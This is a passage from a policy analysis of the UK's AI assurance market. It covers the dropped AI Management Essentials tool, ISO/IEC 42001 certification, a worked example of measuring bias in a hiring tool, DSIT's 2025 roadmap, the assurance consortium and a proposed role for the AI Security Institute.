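One entry in the Portfolio addresses this problem for much more powerful customers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a standard document in which suppliers record evidence about a system's legality, security, performance and ethics. Security agencies would require this evidence in their contracts, but the Institute still lists suppliers' reluctance to share it as a limitation. A small firm buying a standard subscription has far less bargaining power. In June 2026 the Federation of Small Businesses called for AI "model cards", short documents describing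 a system, for small firms (Clark, 2026, *FSB Calls For AI "Model Cards" For Small Firms*). That would put more of the work on vendors, who have the information.

DSIT had better grounds for dropping the purchasing requirement, at least in the form it had proposed. Without an audit, the rule would have favoured suppliers willing to claim the most, and small firms would have found it hardest to comply. But respondents had suggested ways to address both problems, including an audit, which DSIT's response did not discuss. Checking suppliers' answers could have brought work to the independent assurance firms that the government wanted to encourage. DSIT offered no other purchasing rule in AIME's place.

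DSIT's weakest argument concerned standards. Some respondents had asked it to link the tool explicitly to the law and to existing frameworks. DSIT replied that linking to specific laws and standards would not be appropriate because there were too many and they were changing too fast. Upkeep is a real concern, since the *Introduction to AI assurance* names particular standards and has not been updated for years. But DSIT created AIME because these documents were so numerous and complex, and small firms are the least able to keep track of them alone.

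DSIT could have avoided much of the upkeep by linking to the Hub's database. The government has since done this in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for its own departments, which directs readers to the Hub for relevant standards and training. In an answer published by UK Parliament, the government also said that small firms should consider EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI. Guidance without links to standards would be simpler to maintain, but a firm that followed it would find it harder to show a customer or an outside assessor which recognised requirements it had met.

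### Has the new guidance appeared?

DSIT had settled on a replacement well before it announced that it was dropping AIME. In a contract notice dated 19 August 2025, the department said it was developing two pieces of guidance in response to the consultation, for publication that September (DSIT, 2025). One, "AI Govern", would help organisations that deploy AI to govern it and to check that they had taken effective steps to assure it. DSIT was paying about £67,000 before VAT for outside expertise on the technical part, which covered how to measure, evaluate and reduce the risks.

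DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) in September 2025, but apparently did not publish either guide then. The consultation response, published five months later, did not mention AI Govern by name or give a date for new guidance. Neither guide appears to have come out by early December 2026, and it is unclear who would publish them now that the government is dividing DSIT's work among other departments.

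Several newer publications cover related topics. In the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. A small firm could borrow the method, but the toolkit assumes a team with legal, security and data specialists. On 1 December, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced discounts and free training on digital and AI tools for small firms (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). That scheme aims to get more firms using AI.

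The nearest substitute for AIME is probably *AI Governance for Business* (2026), which came out of work with BridgeAI's priority sectors: agriculture, construction, the creative industries and transport. Businesses can use its framework to describe each use of AI consistently, then identify the risks and decide how to reduce them. Starting from a particular use avoids some of the trouble AIME had with organisations of different sizes and roles, though a firm using bought-in AI will still depend on what its vendor will disclose.

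## What part do standards play when an outside firm checks an AI system?

An employer that wants an outside check of its recruitment tool can hire a certification body to audit how the employer manages its AI, or a testing firm to measure how the tool treats applicants. The two checks rely on different kinds of standard, and another standard covers the certification bodies themselves.

| Document | Subject of the check | What a good result shows |
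|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | It has working policies, roles and procedures for AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | An AI system's data and results | How much the results differ between groups, on a stated measure |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A firm that certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | It is competent to audit AI management systems |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems.

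BSI uses ISO/IEC TR 24027 in its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which examines a system's algorithms, models and data to see whether it performs as intended. DSIT suggested in its 2025 roadmap that a future certification scheme could check assurance firms' bias audits against the document. The document would need rewriting first, because it is a technical report ("TR"), a type of ISO document that gives information but sets no requirements. An auditor can use its methods but can't judge whether anyone complies with it.

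### A worked example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through the employer's tool, which shortlists 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The tool shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate (0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70).

A measurement standard can specify how to calculate this figure: what counts as selection, which groups to compare and which rate to divide by which. Two testing firms with the same data should then get the same answer. Without such rules, one might report a ratio of 0.70 and the other a gap of 18 percentage points, and the employer might think they disagreed.

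The choice of measure is harder to standardise. Suppose experienced recruiters thought that 60 of the men and 42 of the women were qualified, and the tool shortlisted exactly those people. The ratio of selection rates is still 0.70, but the tool treats men and women equally if the measure is the share of qualified applicants it shortlists. If the recruiters underrated the women, however, this second measure would hide the bias. The employer has to judge how far to trust the recruiters, because that can't be calculated.

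The sample is also small. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) is about 0.53 to 0.93. A standard can require testers to report this range, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence justifies withdrawing the tool.

The tool's ratio of 0.70 would fail the rule of thumb in US guidelines from 1978, which sets the minimum acceptable ratio at four-fifths, or 0.80. Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets no minimum ratio. Under its rules on indirect discrimination, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A tribunal would therefore weigh the ratio as evidence alongside the employer's justification.

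Suppose the employer also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier's auditors will have looked for a procedure for assessing risks such as bias, a person responsible for it and records showing that staff follow it. The employer could have measured the ratio, recorded its reasons for accepting 0.70 and kept the certificate. Certification makes it more likely that someone measured the ratio, and it gives an outside tester some records to start from. But it does not prove that the tool is fair. UKAS accreditation of the certifier does not prove this either, because UKAS never tests the tool.

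### Who can certify AI management?

In September 2025 UKAS named seven certification bodies that were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and said that 12 more were working on their applications. Its assessors were observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to gain accreditation. ISOQAR had gained it by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also been accredited. By December 2026 UKAS had ended its pilot and moved the assessments to its ordinary operations team, and it was still accepting applications. Customers can look up accredited certifiers on the UKAS website.

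UKAS also now accredits PECB, a personnel certification firm, to certify individuals as lead auditors or lead implementers of ISO/IEC 42001. This is a change since the 2025 roadmap, in which DSIT reported that no UKAS-accredited organisation certified competence in AI assurance. But all of these accreditations concern management systems, so they do not help the employer find a firm that is good at measuring bias.

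### The 2025 roadmap

DSIT named four barriers to a trusted third-party assurance market. The first was quality, which customers could not easily judge. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum report as finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT's summary of the same report a year earlier was slightly weaker, because it also counted tools that only mentioned such metrics.

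The second barrier was that assurance firms struggled to hire people who knew about machine learning as well as law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

The third barrier was access to information. Some assessments need only documents, while others require access to the training data or the model's inner workings. Clients worry about commercial secrets. They may also create a security risk by handing over more than the assessor needs. DSIT listed possible remedies, including secure environments where an auditor can test a system without taking a copy of it. The AI Security Institute had piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

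The last problem was innovation. New AI capabilities require new tests, but investors had little incentive to fund those tests, and developers and assessors had few places to work together. DSIT responded with the Innovation Fund, most of which has gone to the Centre for AI Measurement.

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality:

- certify or register the individuals who do the work
- certify the processes they use, such as a bias audit
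- accredit the firms that employ them

It chose to start with individuals and work towards an AI assurance profession, with auditing as the likely first specialism. Certification of AI products was outside the roadmap's scope. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, which DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics, had suggested accreditation schemes for assurance products as well as professionals.

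DSIT chose this order because standards and the market were immature. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agreed on a method when they did not, and could discourage firms from changing it as practice improved. It could also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accrediting assurance firms would have limited effect while there were so few standards to certify against, and the firms' services varied too much for one set of requirements. In 2021, CDEI had expected roughly the opposite order, with accredited schemes first.

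The argument is only partly convincing. A code of ethics can forbid auditors from hiding bad results, whatever technical method they use, and a trained auditor can adopt a better test before a committee revises a document. But a test of competence also needs agreed content, because two honest, registered auditors could otherwise choose different measures for the hiring data above and reach opposite conclusions. DSIT accepted part of this point: it thought a regulated professional body would be premature and wanted a skills framework first.

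Events have also weakened the case for DSIT's decision to put one route first for the whole market. UKAS accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 less than three months after the roadmap came out, while the profession still has no published code. Management certification was ready for accreditation because it had a suitable standard. Bias testing lacked one, and a register of auditors will not create it. It would have made more sense for DSIT to choose a route for each service.

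### How large is the market?

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and producing £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to make it). About half were AI developers (225) or companies that use AI and do assurance in house (33). The rest were 182 diversified firms and 84 specialists. The specialists, whose core business is assurance, produced £0.36 billion in gross value added.

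The 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 but also refers to "161 UK-based assurance firms", citing the same 2024 study. The study's main report does not include 161, and no combination of its four groups adds up to it. The figure is most likely a narrower count, perhaps of firms with headquarters in the UK, but DSIT did not define it. 84 is the clearer figure for the number of businesses that mainly sell assurance.

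The forecasts need similar care. Frontier Economics estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of the barriers still in place. The roadmap raised this to £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption fall, but did not show the calculation. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%. The roadmap's foreword says the market could reach "over £18.8 billion", but the minister's statement to Parliament on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), says "as much as £18.8 billion", which is more suitable wording for a best-case figure.

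### The consortium

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which DSIT convened in June 2026 for an initial year, is now responsible for work on the AI assurance profession. BCS leads it, and the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of AI) and the Chartered Quality Institute. It also includes two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. BCS's list of founding members includes no specialist AI assurance firm, though techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

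The consortium has three main tasks for its first year:

- a voluntary code of ethics
- a framework of the skills that different assurance jobs require
- a map of the information that assessors need from their clients

BCS has since set out five workstreams. These add a process for registering people who follow the code, and recommendations on data standards, international compatibility and the future of the profession.

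techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that all three main tasks were still under way in September 2026. The consortium does not appear to have published any of the results by early December, but they are not late, since the first year runs until June 2027. The map of information needs may prove the most useful of the three because assessors could attach it to a contract, though it would not oblige anyone to hand over the information.

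BCS has an interest in the outcome because it already sells professional qualifications, and a new profession would create a market for more. It called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared, and DSIT cited that call as evidence of demand. BCS then said its recommendations featured throughout the roadmap. Its experience of running professional registers is a good reason to choose it, but the consortium should let other bodies compete to offer any certification that follows.

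In a statement published by BCS, Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the Institute's research had found that professionalising the sector would help developers and deployers demonstrate trustworthiness and would support responsible results from AI. The Institute's support carries some weight because it does not represent the assurance industry, but it is also a member of the consortium and so shares responsibility for the plan.

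### Has the new government kept the policy?

Andy Burnham's government, which replaced Keir Starmer's in July 2026, has neither cancelled the roadmap nor clearly recommitted to it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept the AI brief, gained the right to attend cabinet and now works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, which favours continuity. But after the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear where the consortium would sit.

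The consortium's work continued into the autumn. Narayan gave the clearest statement of the new government's priorities in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), telling Parliament in October that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. That is also the basic argument for third-party assurance. However, the state would carry out most of the measures in the statement: testing of advanced models by the AI Security Institute, stronger cyber defences and plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify claims about AI systems. The statement mentioned neither the roadmap nor the consortium.

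### Voluntary demand and access

A better supply of assessors will achieve little if few organisations hire them. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT's 2024 study, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. Frontier Economics listed incentives for using assurance among its policy options, but the roadmap contains none, and the earlier idea of making government suppliers complete AI Management Essentials has since been dropped. A briefing published by the Social Market Foundation recommended a three-year plan for introducing mandatory AI assurance standards.

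The trade association techUK replied in effect, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), that demand is already growing, because investors, insurers and purchasing teams are starting to ask for evidence. It gave no figures, and some of its members sell assurance. A stronger reply is that compulsory checks would be premature where the measures are still disputed. For example, a legal minimum ratio of 0.80 would be easy to enforce, but a vendor could meet it by adjusting the shortlist without making the tool any better at judging applicants. The government could still require organisations to run and disclose a test without setting a pass mark.

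A legal duty to test would not give auditors access to a vendor's system unless the vendor also had to cooperate. The employer in the example can calculate the 0.70 from its own shortlist, but an auditor may need the vendor's help to find out why the tool favours men. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the law for letting powerful developers pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. A vendor that can pass on liability has little reason to open its system to an auditor.

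The same weakness exists for the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers to obtain access. The committee also saw AI assurance as a potentially valuable export.

### BSI's several roles

BSI publishes standards, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, tests algorithms and sits on the consortium that will define the skills assessors need. It could gain commercially from rules that suit its services. UKAS, which accredits BSI's certification work, also sits on the consortium.

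One safeguard is the ring fence in BSI's agreement with the government. Another is that the applicant for accreditation was a separate company, BSI Assurance UK Ltd. UKAS also checks the impartiality of certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from selling management-system consultancy. BSI has competitors too, since ISOQAR and LRQA can offer accredited certificates against the same standard. By March 2026 BSI had also announced accreditation from the American and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026), so it does not depend on UKAS's judgement alone.

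These safeguards are reasonably strong for certification but weaker for the consortium, where BSI helps to write the skills framework and rival certifiers are not founding members. Publishing drafts for open comment, as BSI does with standards, would be a simple remedy. The accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover BSI's algorithm testing, so it is not evidence of that service's quality.

### Should the AI Security Institute anchor the market?

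*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposed in November that the AI Security Institute should support the domestic assurance industry as well as test advanced models. The proposal followed a White House request that leading AI developers withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The Institute regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed how much its main work depends on goodwill.

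Under their plan, the Institute would develop Inspect, its free software for evaluating AI models, into a common tool for assurance firms, which would reduce the cost of entering the market. The Institute would also help the government set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS could then accredit the firms that met them. This would give public buyers a list of suppliers, and the firms would have a mark of quality to show private customers.

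The second part is more valuable because government contracts would create demand that the consortium cannot. It would also give accreditors definite testing requirements, which the 2025 roadmap lacked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the Institute's remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

The plan suits some parts of the market better than others. In the roadmap, DSIT distinguished the Institute's work on the security risks of advanced AI from assurance across the whole supply chain. A firm that assesses an AI agent for a power network could use much of what the Institute knows. But the employer with the hiring tool needs expertise in employment and equality law, because running Inspect cannot establish whether 0.70 is acceptable.

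Ministers want the Institute to have some role in standards. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said it would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". The remark was about Britain's work with other countries on advanced AI, which is very different from accrediting the firms that check recruitment software.
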